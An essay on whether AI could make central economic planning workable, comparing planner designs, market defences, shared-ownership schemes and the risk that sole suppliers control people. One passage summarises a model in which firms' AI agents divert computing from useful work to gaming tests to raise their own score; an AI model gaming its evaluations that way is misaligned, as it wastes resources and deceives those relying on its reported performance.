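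Parson imagines an AI called Max with unlimited computing power and asks what could still go wrong. He does not assume that Max has unlimited data.

Parson also limits what Max may do. Max runs production, but people decide for themselves what to consume. Parson leaves this choice to them mainly because they value the freedom and because their choices give Max up-to-date information about what they want. Goods are still scarce, so consumers have budgets and see prices. Some people still work, though perhaps far fewer than today. Firms still exist, with human or AI managers, and Max mainly controls their dealings with one another and with consumers.

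#### Quantity Max

The first design works like a traditional central planner. Max tells each firm what inputs it will receive and how much to produce. Because Max can calculate anything, the quantities always match.

Parson rejects this design because managers have their own interests and know things that Max does not. A shoe factory could fill an order for 10,000 pairs with shoes that soon fall apart. The manager could also take some of the leather, mistreat the workers or dump waste in a river. More detailed orders would help, but they would also remove the reasons for having a manager. More computing power would not solve the problem, because the manager could still hide things.

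This objection would be weaker in a fully automated economy. If Max ran the shoe factory directly, no manager could cheat. The problem could return if separate AI systems ran the factories. Parson suggests these systems might aim to enrich their own firms, or might disagree with Max about what was good for society.

#### Price Max

In the second design, Max sets the price of everything, including wages, and firms decide what to do at those prices. Firms keep enough of their profit that managers can earn more by cutting waste or making better shoes. This is close to Lange's system, except that Lange left wages and the prices of consumer goods to the market. Max would have to suppress black markets, or people would trade at other prices.

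To set the right prices, Max needs information about what resources exist, how firms could use them and what people want. Parson thinks much of this is already available from sensors, company accounts and online purchases. Max could also react faster than human planners, who had to set the same prices for long periods. For example, it could cut the price of a day-old muffin in a single shop.

Some data would still be hard to get. Max could order firms to hand over their records, but people might lie, and skilled workers often can't put what they know into words. Parson assumes that better sensors, penalties for lying and rewards for honesty would keep these problems manageable, though he admits that others may disagree.

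Even if he is right, most of this effort would only reproduce prices the market already generates. Price Max would improve on the market only where market prices were wrong.

#### Pigovian Max

Parson's preferred design therefore lets buyers and sellers agree on a price first, and then adds a tax or subsidy. Economists call such corrections Pigovian, after Arthur Pigou. Suppose a tank of fuel costs 50 and burning it does 20 worth of damage to other people. Max adds a tax of 20, and the buyer pays 70. If a vaccination costs 40 and gives other people 15 worth of protection, Max subtracts a subsidy of 15, and the buyer pays 25. Both sides see the correction before they commit.

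Max would also tax away the extra profits that firms make from market power. For a natural monopoly, such as an electricity grid, this would resemble existing regulation that limits a company's rate of return. Max could do the same for any firm with large profits of this kind, so firms would have much less reason to spend money keeping competitors out.

A more ambitious version would tax each deal individually. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 10 for a lamp and the seller would accept as little as 6. Max could take 1 of the 4 units of gain and the sale would still go ahead, whereas a flat tax of 5 would prevent it. In principle, Max could raise all its revenue without stopping any worthwhile trade. But it would need to know the most each buyer would pay, which would require very close scrutiny of people's lives. That raises the danger of tyranny that Parson discusses.

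Pigovian Max needs less data than Price Max, because the market supplies the starting prices. It still has to estimate, for instance, how much harm pollution does and how much people care about it. Parson thinks Pigovian Max could at least copy the crude methods regulators use today, and probably improve on them.

The starting prices might also become less reliable once people knew that Max would change them. Buyers and sellers might manipulate their first price, bargain less hard, or miss a good deal because they did not expect a subsidy. Max might then have to calculate some prices itself to check them, and lose part of its advantage over Price Max.

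Pigovian Max has the strongest case of the three designs, though Parson acknowledges that it looks more like a comprehensive regulator than a central planner. Governments already tax fuel and subsidise vaccines, so the advantage of Pigovian Max over present arrangements depends on how much better it could measure harms and market power, and on whether governments would let it act on the results.

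It also would not need worldwide power. One country could adopt it, provided that it applied similar corrections to imports and exports. Otherwise people could avoid a tax on fuel-intensive goods by buying them abroad.

### Who would invent new things

Parson accepts that past planned economies had a reputation for being dull and rigid, and he treats innovation as a separate problem for Max. Small variations are the easiest part. Max could reward firms that offer unusual products and alert producers to unmet demand. It could also run small experiments, such as offering a better price to firms that try a new design and tracking whether people buy it.

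This works less well for inventions that differ greatly from anything on sale, because Max has no purchase data to show whether people want them. Parson suggests that Max could do research itself, which would be a large addition to its job. It could search patents and scientific papers for promising ideas. He mentions a system that had won a contest to predict the structure of proteins as an early sign that AI could do such work.

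Alternatively, Max could pay human inventors. Patents reward inventors by letting them charge high prices for a time, which keeps some people from using the invention. Max could instead pay salaries or research costs in advance, or give a prize once an invention had proved useful. Parson thinks Max might be able to estimate each invention's value to society and base the reward on that. A prize for a proven invention would be easier to set than a salary for an untested idea, since Max could observe how people used the invention. But inventors would need money to live on before they won the prize, so somebody would still have to fund ideas that might fail.

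Success could also have drawbacks. If Max produced a constant stream of inventions and art, people might stop trying to create their own. Parson also points out that new political and social ideas often come from frustration and conflict. An economy that removed most everyday frustrations might produce fewer such ideas.

Parson reports no experiment and presents his conclusions as provisional, but he describes a smaller version that people could test. "Capital Max" would direct only investment, probably by adjusting what firms pay for capital. It could operate alongside private investors, who already leave many decisions to index funds and trading programs. Its objective would include public benefits and harms as well as financial returns, so a fair comparison with private investors would have to count public effects too. If Capital Max chose badly, firms could still get money elsewhere.

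## The case for markets and private ownership

Parson's preferred planner starts from prices that buyers and sellers have already agreed on, so even his design needs a market. Defenders of markets argue that no planner could replace a market. Many of them also want the machines to stay privately owned, but that is a separate claim, because a state could own every factory and still let the factories trade with one another, while a private owner could grow so large that little trade was left.

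### Choosing between copper and aluminium

Mises opened the debate in 1920 with the essay "Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth". He doubted that planners could compare costs, because if the state owns all machines and materials, nobody trades them, so they have no prices.

Suppose an engineer can wire a town equally well with 10 tonnes of copper or 18 tonnes of aluminium. If copper costs 9,000 a tonne and aluminium 2,500, the copper wiring costs 90,000 and the aluminium 45,000. These prices reflect what other people would pay to use the metal for something else. Without prices, the engineer knows how much of each metal the job needs, but not which choice leaves everyone else worse off. Even if shops still sold bread and shoes at market prices, those prices wouldn't directly show what copper is worth.

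With Kantorovich's shadow prices, a planner who knows every production method and the value of every final good can calculate what a tonne of copper is worth without any trade in copper. Mises's argument therefore has to rest on where the planner's data come from and how long they stay correct. Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy* (2023) cites the economist Joseph Salerno, who points out that the planner's equations describe a single moment, while production takes time and conditions keep changing. A company that builds a factory today has to guess what its products will sell for in several years, and it loses money if it guesses wrong.

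The same article is much less convincing when it claims that computers can't be entrepreneurs because they have no life of their own to improve. People could let a trading program keep what it earns and shut it down when the money runs out.

### What people on the spot know

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek argued that the facts a planner needs are dispersed among millions of people, and that nobody can gather them all in one place. He used tin to show how markets deal with this knowledge problem. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why.

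Lange's planning board could also raise the price of tin when it ran short. But Hayek also cared about what people know of their own circumstances. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a farmer who knows that one corner of a field drains badly. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli imagines a planner deciding whether Sarah should get a car. The planner would need to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount.

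People can't even put some of this knowledge into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that cars now drive themselves, but argues that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something relies on years of dealing with people in the town. That may be true, but the driving example is a reason not to be confident about which skills AI will be unable to learn. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, whom the institute also cites, think that AI could put much tacit knowledge into a form that a central authority could use.

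### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Some knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway, over the objections of the rest of the company. More computing power would not have found the demand in the survey data, because people started wanting a Walkman partly as a result of seeing one.

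A similar story by the economist Israel Kirzner is a weaker case against AI. A mother pays five dollars for a toy that soothes her baby, then sees that it is only a container of marbles. She had marbles in her kitchen and could have made the toy for less than a dollar. Cosmos Institute takes this to show that having all the facts is not the same as noticing an opportunity. But the facts were all available, and a machine that searched through combinations of household objects might well have found this one.

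Don Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985) put discovery at the centre of the debate. Firms act on plans that can't all succeed, and people learn which plans were good by watching the firms compete. Lange's managers follow the board's instructions, so they don't compete in this way. Boettke and Candela's *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) applies this argument to AI and concludes that better computation cannot replace competitive discovery. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, object that followers of Mises and Hayek infer too much from their philosophical picture of the market, and think that technical advances do make planning more feasible.

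The Walkman shows that somebody had to try the idea, but not that it had to be a private owner. Morita overruled his own company, and the head of a state agency could have done the same. Rivalry gives a good idea more chances to find backing. Suppose a single planner and a private investor would each back a good new idea 20 per cent of the time. If ten such investors decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. With the two innovation agencies that Cottrell and Cockshott propose, the chance would be 36 per cent.

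Competition among investors also gives bad ideas more chances. If each of ten investors backs a given bad idea one time in twenty, at least one of them will back it about 40 per cent of the time. Competition is worth this waste if a successful invention brings in far more than a failed one costs.

### When the traders are machines

Martinelli thinks AI systems could not do this discovering. He distinguishes three kinds of agent: those that only respond to their surroundings, as a thermostat does, those that work out how to reach a given goal, and "proactive" agents that set new goals. He argues that entrepreneurs are proactive and that neither AI nor a public agency can be. He concludes that central planning is impossible in principle, however good the technology.

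He sets a very high standard for planning. In a town of 1,000 people, the plan would have to give each person exactly the car they would have chosen in a free market. His argument is also a problem for automated markets. If AI systems can't set new goals, a market run entirely by AI has no entrepreneurs either, so the argument favours human entrepreneurs more than it favours markets. If AI systems can set new goals, a planner could use them too.

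In a footnote to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital, but AI entrepreneurs compete, try out new products and track only the prices that matter to their own ventures. If this worked, it would keep most of what Lavoie valued without private ownership of capital. The state would have to let some of its entrepreneurs fail, though, and it might be tempted to rescue them.

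Private ownership would not guarantee rivalry either. If ten investors consult the same AI model and give it the same data, they may all turn down the same good idea. The chance that somebody backs it could then fall from 89 per cent most of the way back to 20 per cent. To prevent this, the investors would need to differ in their information, aims or methods.

Automated trading could also let a planner calculate some of what can now be learned only through trade. If every trader were a program, the planner could run copies of them all and see what prices they agreed on before any goods moved. But the planner couldn't use this method to learn whether people would like a product they had never seen, or whether a new battery would last ten years.

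### Markets of AI agents

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make markets much cheaper to use. They build on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts help explain how firms are organised. If agents can do these things for almost nothing, companies may buy more from outside and organise less by internal command. Amazon and Walmart would then be weaker evidence that planning is spreading.

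Agents would also bring problems. When a tailored job application takes no effort, employers get too many to read. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare, and an agent that a shopping site provides to customers may steer them towards whatever profits the site. Buying a house is harder to delegate than selling one, because a seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to list them. The chapter leaves out superintelligence, so it describes the next stage of markets better than a fully automated economy.

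In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic tried such a market with real goods (*Project Deal*, 2026). Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and copies of Claude then bargained for them with no human intervention. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that bought an employee a snowboard he already owned, and people then exchanged the goods in person.

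Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, the stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People rated their deals almost equally fair whichever model represented them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

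The participants were volunteers from one company, and they traded things that already existed. The experiment therefore shows that agents can match buyers with sellers, but it does not test how they would handle a new product like the Walkman. It also suggests that if better agents cost more, richer people could gain a little on every trade without anyone noticing.

Simulated markets have had other problems. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), people lost out because their agents made mistakes, rather than because the agents had bad incentives. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) uses AI agents to repeat an earlier experiment in which people bought from better-informed experts. The agents generally took part more often than people had, but their trade was concentrated on fewer sellers, roughly as one might expect if many buyers think alike.

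A market might also have to restrain the agents themselves. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to something that only raises their own score, such as gaming a test. An agent diverts capacity up to the point where

m × Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b)

On the left, Πₐ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful computing, and m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss. The right side is the agent's gain in score from diverting one more unit, which falls as the diverted amount b grows. The parameter ψ measures how much the agent cares about its score, and b₀ is a constant.

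When agents divert more computing, firms have less of it for useful work and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful computing then earns more, which gives agents a reason to stop diverting. But diversion also makes the economy-wide loss more likely, which lowers m and makes honest work less attractive. The model can therefore settle at either low or high diversion.

In the basic model the restraint comes through wages, so it would disappear if nobody worked. A version with two industries has a second restraint, because the price of one industry's product can rise when the other produces more. All of this is theory, and Pinter's rough estimates of the size of these effects come from asking AI models for plausible numbers.

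### Who would own the machines

The case that private ownership would survive automation starts from the fact that shareholders receive dividends whether or not they can do anything a machine can't. Trammell and Patel think that democracy could survive too, and that redistributing income would become easier because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of what they earn to encourage them to work hard.

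Some writers think the main reason to keep private property is that it can spread power among many people. They don't defend it as the most productive arrangement. Large pools of capital earn higher returns, so on efficiency alone they think the state might as well own everything and share the proceeds equally. Private property spreads power only if many people own a substantial amount, and they expect that few will.

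Rising wages used to limit how far capital owners could pull ahead. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated more hammers, each one earned less and the people who used them earned more. Robots that need no human hands would remove this limit. Ownership is also already very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Poorer people's wealth is largely in their homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain much less from automation than companies.

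Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks that forecasts of labour's share of income falling to zero assume an extreme case. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must keep growing without limit. Capital can only keep growing if its return, after wear and obsolescence, always stays above the 3 to 5 per cent a year that savers might require to delay spending. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chips reduce the value of this year's. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there.

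This is a good reason to doubt that wages will stop mattering soon. It is less reassuring about whether ownership of capital will become concentrated. Wages would let people who own no capital save and buy shares, but one fortune could still grow faster than the rest for a long time.

### From one per cent to half

Suppose one family owns 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and its fortune grows g faster each year than total wealth does. With continuous compounding, its share after t years is

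share = 0.01 × e^(g × t)

It reaches one half when e^(g × t) equals 50, which takes about 130 years if the lead is 3 percentage points and about 26 years if the lead is 15 points.

These figures slightly understate the time needed in most real cases. As the family gets richer, its own wealth makes up more of the total, so keeping the same lead over the total requires a growing lead over everyone else. By the time it owns half, a 3-point lead over the total is a 6-point lead over everyone else. If its lead over everyone else stays fixed, the family needs somewhat longer.

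| Yearly lead | Years to own half, if the lead is over total wealth | Years to own half, if the lead is over everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 391 | 460 |
| 3 points | 130 | 153 |
| 15 points | 26 | 31 |

The important assumption is that the lead lasts. Dividing the fortune between two heirs every 30 years lowers each branch's annual growth by about 2.3 percentage points, which would cancel most of a 3-point lead. Fortunes have also shrunk when heirs spent them. Trammell and Patel expect these limits to weaken, because families can set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending the money, and AI may make such commitments easier to keep. They also expect everyone with the same budget for investment advice to get equally good advice. That would shrink the differences among the very rich, so a small group of owners seems more likely than a single one.

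Even so, a market could produce something close to a single allocator without anyone planning it. If one owner held nearly all the machines and ran them as one company, Mises's argument would apply to that company, because machines would move between its divisions by internal order and have no market prices. The owner could tell the divisions to trade with one another, but a state could do the same with its own enterprises.

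Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy, a high tax on capital that rises with wealth, has a similar problem. Owners can move their investment to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years at an interest rate of 5 per cent, or in less than a year at 100 per cent. The tax would therefore need very strong international coordination, and a body that could enforce it everywhere would already have one of the powers that Bostrom attributes to a singleton. Albrecht adds that as long as people still work, taxing capital leaves them with less equipment and lower wages.

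### What would protect an owner without force

A share is a claim that other people have to honour. Today small shareholders rely on courts and police to enforce that claim, and governments need the public as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with a robot army could put down revolts without needing popular support. But they argue that people can still have power through their ability to destroy things, even if their labour is no longer needed. Perhaps a society could share this power widely, giving people enough to have a say but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

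The essay doesn't explain how to do this, and a reader's comment below it gives two reasons for doubt. Biological weapons, the essay's example of such power, threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. And if ordinary people were that dangerous, a state would have reason to keep fewer of them or watch them more closely.

Rivalry among large owners may offer better protection. Suppose ten owners each hold a tenth of the machines and none could defeat the other nine. Each benefits from courts that stop the others from seizing property, and the same courts could protect someone with a hundred shares. But the ten could also agree to respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's, so small owners would still need a vote or some other way to be heard. If one owner came to hold most of the machines and the weapons, even the other large owners would have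 little protection.

People could also lose their wealth without anyone seizing it. The same comment argues that AI systems will know much better than people which new kinds of capital are worth owning, and will buy them first. Human owners would sell too cheaply or keep the wrong assets, and their share of the world's wealth could shrink towards zero. Courts that only enforced contracts would not prevent this, because the owners would have agreed to every sale.

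## The case for shared ownership

People who can sell their shares in the machines can also lose them, which is one reason to give people claims they can't sell. Supporters of shared ownership want to do this without putting a single authority in charge. Some would give goods away, some would let elected bodies plan production, and others would keep the market and pay everyone a dividend. Each proposal still needs an institution to hold the assets and settle disputes, and that institution might end up deciding who gets what.

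### Free goods, and who owns the designs

In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani argues that when machines can make something for almost nothing, people should get it free. He expects solar power, automation, asteroid mining and lab-grown meat to make energy, labour, materials and food much cheaper. A company can't profit from something that costs nothing to copy unless it stops people copying it, so he thinks markets will keep such goods artificially scarce. He would start with free housing, transport, education, health care and information.

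In *Anti-Star Trek*, the American writer Peter Frase (2010) describes how abundance could go wrong. He starts from the television series, where people have no money, need not work and get what they want from machines called replicators, and then adds strict intellectual property. In the passage that P2P Foundation reposted, Captain Picard has to pay the owner of the replicator pattern for hot Earl Grey tea every time he orders a cup. The licence also forbids using one replicator to make another. People therefore need an income to pay the fees, although the replicators have taken over most of the work.

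Frase (2016), in *Four futures*, turns this into one of four possible societies:

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism: everyone shares in the plenty | Rentism: people pay whoever owns the designs |
| Scarcity | Socialism: everyone shares what there is | Exterminism: the powerful keep what there is |

Rentism needs an enforcer because, as Frase points out in *anti-Star Trek*, private property depends on a state to define what counts as property and which rights come with it. If one company or ministry licensed every pattern, it could refuse somebody a meal even though the meal cost nothing to make. Abundance would therefore not prevent a single body from controlling who gets what. Bastani's rule would remove this power by letting everyone copy the patterns, but people would still need access to replicators and energy.

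Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias' *Why Hate Anti-Star Trek?* that Frase condemns inequality based on property but accepts Starfleet, which has a steep hierarchy and a large budget. Frase (2011) replies in *Anti-Star Trek Revisited* that he was interested in abundance and deliberately left scarce goods out of the thought experiment. This answers the charge of favouritism, but free provision still lacks a rule for allocating scarce goods such as starships or seafront flats, so it can be only part of an economy. Frase may well agree, since he supports a basic income and shorter working days and, according to Szetela's review, expects a mixture of all four futures.

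### Planning by councils

Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel developed participatory economics, set out in a 1991 book, partly to divide scarce goods without markets or central planners. Workers form a council in each workplace, and consumers form one in each neighbourhood. A facilitation board announces estimated prices for goods, materials and kinds of labour. Consumer councils then propose what they want to use, and worker councils propose what they want to make and what they need for it. The board adjusts its prices for shortages and surpluses, as Lange's would, and the councils revise their proposals until they match.

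Suppose a bakery offers bread worth 1,000 and asks for labour and materials worth 900. The other councils have good reason to approve its proposal. If it asks for 1,100, it has to change the proposal or explain what the figures leave out, such as the apprentices it is training.

Unlike in Lange's system, the corrections happen on paper before production starts, so factories don't have to work with the wrong prices in the meantime. Workers also write the proposals themselves, whereas Lange relied on managers.

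Albert and Hahnel try to keep the facilitation board from becoming the allocator by giving it almost no discretion. The board follows a fixed rule for changing prices, so a computer could do the job, and anyone with the published proposals could check the result. This protects well against a biased board, provided that the board can't hide proposals or change the rule.

Full automation would be a bigger problem. Albert and Hahnel want to pay people for their effort, as judged by their colleagues, with allowances for those who can't work. If nobody worked, everyone would live on an allowance, and whoever set the allowance would set everyone's income. The worker councils would also be empty, so somebody else would have to write the proposals for the machines.

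### Two kinds of money

In *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, the Spanish edition of an essay in New Left Review, Benanav (2025) keeps markets but removes profit from them. He also rejects the idea that an algorithm could find the best plan. People want good housing, interesting work and a stable climate, and he thinks no single unit can measure all of these. A planner can discard any plan that costs more and delivers less of everything, but people have to choose among the rest. They would therefore need to settle the objective function before using Kantorovich's method.

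In Benanav's scheme, everyone gets free public services and a basic income, and people who work also get pay. The income and pay come in "credits", which can buy only consumer goods. Firms use a separate currency, "points", to rent land, labour and equipment and to buy materials from one another. Nobody can exchange one currency for the other, so a highly paid surgeon can buy a better holiday but not a factory. Everyone also gets an equal budget of "free points" to give to political, cultural and civic groups.

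Firms that sell to consumers receive points in proportion to what people spend on their products. Suppose society issues 8 million points and assigns a quarter of them, 2 million, to consumer goods. A bakery that takes in 0.2 per cent of all consumer spending gets 4,000 points. If voters cut the share for consumer goods to 20 per cent, the bakery gets 3,200 for the same sales. Points that a firm doesn't use expire, so it gains nothing by hoarding them.

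The Soviet Union also kept two kinds of money separate. Its factories dealt with one another in non-cash roubles, which the state bank controlled, while households used cash. Benanav says this separation broke down when reforms in the late 1980s loosened financial controls, and unpaid debts and missed deliveries followed. He expects the separation to be more reliable with digital money, because the software would not allow any conversion and a public ledger would record every transaction.

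Software can block the conversion of points, but it can't easily distinguish a training trip from a holiday. A firm could spend points on excellent lunches for its staff without converting any. Benanav's evaluation committees would look for firms that treat themselves too generously, but they would have to judge each case.

### From a proposal to a plan

Benanav's firms run their daily business themselves and choose their own suppliers. They need outside approval to expand. If the bakery wanted to double its size, the process would go roughly like this:

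1. Voters decide how to divide all points between public services, consumer goods, associations, administration and future investment. Benanav's example is 25, 25, 20, 15 and 15 per cent. A survey might then divide the investment points among boards for different sectors.
2. The board for food, with representatives of workers, consumers and communities, studies data on the sector and asks for proposals. Technical experts sit on the board or advise it.
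3. The bakery submits a proposal with its costs, risks, effects on suppliers and wider benefits. Other people can propose a new firm instead.
4. The board's staff check the cost estimates, and anyone affected can argue for or against the proposal in public.
5. The board votes. It can fund several compatible proposals, but if only one can go ahead, a simple majority decides. Representatives who expect serious long-term harm can start a veto process, and the bakery can revise a blocked proposal and try again.
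6. A committee chosen by lot later reports on how the investment turned out, including failures.

Changes that affect many sectors, such as ending the use of fossil fuels, would go to a temporary Coordination Committee. It would draw up competing plans, and the public would choose one by referendum. The committee could then offer to pay for projects, but the sector boards would still have to approve them. Benanav suggests perhaps three such committees could exist at a time.

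Benanav insists that no central authority or algorithm would dictate the details of production. The ledger's forecasts are only recommendations, and a firm that thinks a board has treated it unfairly can go to an independent court. People also don't have to reach consensus, because a vote settles disagreements and production continues. Benanav contrasts this with the economist Pat Devine's scheme, in which coordination depends on consensus and, as Benanav reads it, stops when people can't reach one.

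Each board would still be very powerful within its sector. It would create, change and close firms, and an inventor it turned down couldn't go to a bank. As safeguards, Benanav has boards set aside points for new firms, lets voters remove representatives, and uses free points to fund campaigns against those in office. These make it easier to replace a bad board, but they don't provide a second source of investment while it is there. Two rival boards in each sector would help, though they would duplicate some projects.

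The first step matters even more, because the division of points affects every firm. A government that cancelled elections and kept control of the ledger could cut off any sector or association. Benanav's division of powers would make this harder, but it relies on courts and officials refusing to cooperate with such a government.

His scheme would cope with full automation better than participatory economics, since public services and a basic income don't depend on anyone's effort, though worker-run firms would need someone else to run them. For the transition, *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026) proposes a series of reforms, each of which would shift power and make the next one easier. But private owners would still have much of their wealth during the early reforms, when they could do most to stop the later ones.

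### Enough for everyone

All of these schemes could still aim to produce as much as possible. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want to replace that aim with "satisficing", which means meeting separate needs without exceeding environmental limits. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which opposes economic growth as a goal for rich countries. They argue that efficiency alone won't protect the environment, because a company that makes its factory more efficient usually produces more. They would therefore put a fixed cap on resources, such as the energy data centres may use.

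Suppose a town needs at least 20 homes and 30 units of care. A home takes 2 units of energy and a unit of care takes 1, so meeting both needs takes 70. If energy is capped at 100, the town can use the remaining 30 for 15 more homes, 30 more units of care, or some of each, or it can leave the energy unused. If the cap is 60, the town can't meet both needs, and somebody has to decide whether to break the cap or leave a need unmet. Satisficing narrows the choice, but someone still has to make it.

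O'Neill and colleagues also think a post-growth economy would make AI safer. They fear that a superintelligence built in an economy devoted to endless growth might pursue growth and treat people as resources. This argument is weak as it stands, because companies can seek growth without training their AI systems to maximise it. A stronger argument is that companies racing for profit have reasons to cut corners on safety. Non-profit laboratories under collective ownership would have fewer such reasons, though rival governments might race anyway.

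O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could remove the old objection that efficient planning is too hard to compute. Societies could then allocate more by need, through universal public services, and less by price. The AI would prepare a range of policies, which people would debate and vote on directly. O'Neill and colleagues also want to prioritize AI that people use as a tool over systems that act on their own.

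An AI that drafts every policy would have a lot of influence even without a vote. If it offered three ways to house people and left out a fourth, most voters might never think of the fourth. People would need a way to add their own proposals, and preferably a second AI to check the first one's figures.

The paper supports what Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance, with many overlapping centres of authority, as an alternative to both markets and central control. But it also finds a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics organisation. These ideas are hard to combine, because if one laboratory had the only advanced AI, whoever ran it might be able to ignore all the other centres.

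### A dividend from a public fund

A public wealth fund would change much less. The fund owns shares on behalf of the public, companies still compete, and people spend their dividends as they like. Alaska has paid such a dividend since 1982 from a fund built on its oil revenue. The formula in state law is roughly

dividend = ½ × 0.21 × (the fund's net income over five years) ÷ (number of eligible residents)

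If the fund earned $24 billion over five years and 630,000 people qualified, each would get $4,000.

In practice, the legislature decides how much Alaskans get. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that the formula did not bind the legislature or prevent a veto. A 2018 law limits what the state can take from the fund each year, currently to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. Politicians divide that money between dividends and public services. In 2025 they paid $1,000 per person, although the governor had proposed about $3,900.

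Alaska shows that a fund can pay everyone for decades without directing the economy, but also that a government can easily reduce the payment when it needs the money. Most Alaskans can absorb a smaller dividend because they have other income. In an economy without wages, a vote to cut the dividend could halve what most people live on.

A larger fund would also have more power over companies. Alaska's fund can't tell companies what to make because it owns only small stakes in many of them around the world. If one fund owned all the machines, its managers could decide what gets made. Defenders could reply that the fund need not use this power. It could hold non-voting shares, or the public could divide its holdings among several independent funds. The state could also let AI entrepreneurs compete using its capital, as Trammell and Patel suggest. These measures would prevent a single group of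 managers from making all production decisions, though one legislature might still control all the dividends.

AI companies have shown some interest in such funds. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among possible responses to economic disruption, without endorsing them.

### Windfall pledges and shares of computing power

A fund could acquire its shares through a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under the clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a significant share of the world's output.

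Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and a company pledges none of its first $100 billion of profit, 1 per cent of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, 20 per cent between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and half of anything above that.

| Yearly profit | Amount given away | Per person, for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | $26 |
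| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $851 |

Under this schedule, even a company that earned a fifth of the world's output would not give people enough to live on in most countries. A steeper schedule would give them more, but fewer companies might sign it.

Supporters reply that companies have reason to sign early, while such profits are unlikely and the promise costs them little. A signed contract would also be easier to enforce than a vague promise to share. But the company would owe the most when it was richest and perhaps more powerful than the government whose courts would have to enforce the contract. A pledge therefore works best if no company gets that far ahead. Somebody would also have to decide how to spend the money, and a charity that handed out trillions of dollars a year would itself be a major allocator of resources.

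In 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs an advanced AI and could use, sell or donate it. If computing power became the scarcest input in the economy, this share would gain value, whereas a fixed cash payment would not.

The owner of the data centre would still have to honour the claim. A single provider could shut people out, but if several companies accepted the same shares, anyone refused by one could go to another. Permanent sales would bring back the problem of the jointly owned flat, because a few buyers could collect most of the shares. People could instead lease out their share for one calendar year at a time. That would stop anyone from selling a lifetime's claim in a bad month, as long as courts refused to enforce private contracts that promised away future years.

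## The warning that control over resources becomes control over people

A dividend, a ration or a share of computing power is only as safe as the body that provides it. If one body provides for everyone, it can do worse than pay too little. It can threaten to cut off people who criticise it. The argument that control over resources turns into control over people has four steps:

1. Everyone needs things they can't make alone, such as food, a home and electricity.
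2. When many suppliers offer these things, people can survive a refusal. A tenant who quarrels with one landlord can rent from another.
3. A sole supplier removes that escape, so people have to stay on good terms with it.
4. If the supplier can also set different terms for each person, it can punish people without arresting them, or even refusing them anything.

Suppose each employer in a town would turn away a known critic of the government 70 per cent of the time. The chance that the critic is turned away everywhere is 70 per cent if the town has one employer, but about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) if it has ten that decide independently.

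However, having many suppliers or employers protects people only if each makes its own decisions. If ten employers share a blacklist, a worker on it is no better off than with one employer. From 1947, the big Hollywood studios refused to hire writers and actors they suspected of communism, although no law required this. Some writers kept selling scripts under other names, and two of Dalton Trumbo's won Oscars.

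### Trotsky and the sole employer

The best-known statement of the third step comes from Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution whom Stalin drove into exile. In *The Revolution Betrayed*, Trotsky (1936) writes that the Communist Party had just expelled hundreds of thousands of its members. The police sent the most active to prisons and camps, and Stalin, through the newspaper Pravda, advised local officials not to give the others work. Where the state was the only employer, Trotsky wrote, this meant "death by slow starvation". He said the old rule that people who didn't work wouldn't eat had become "who does not obey shall not eat". The authorities also prosecuted relatives who helped exiles.

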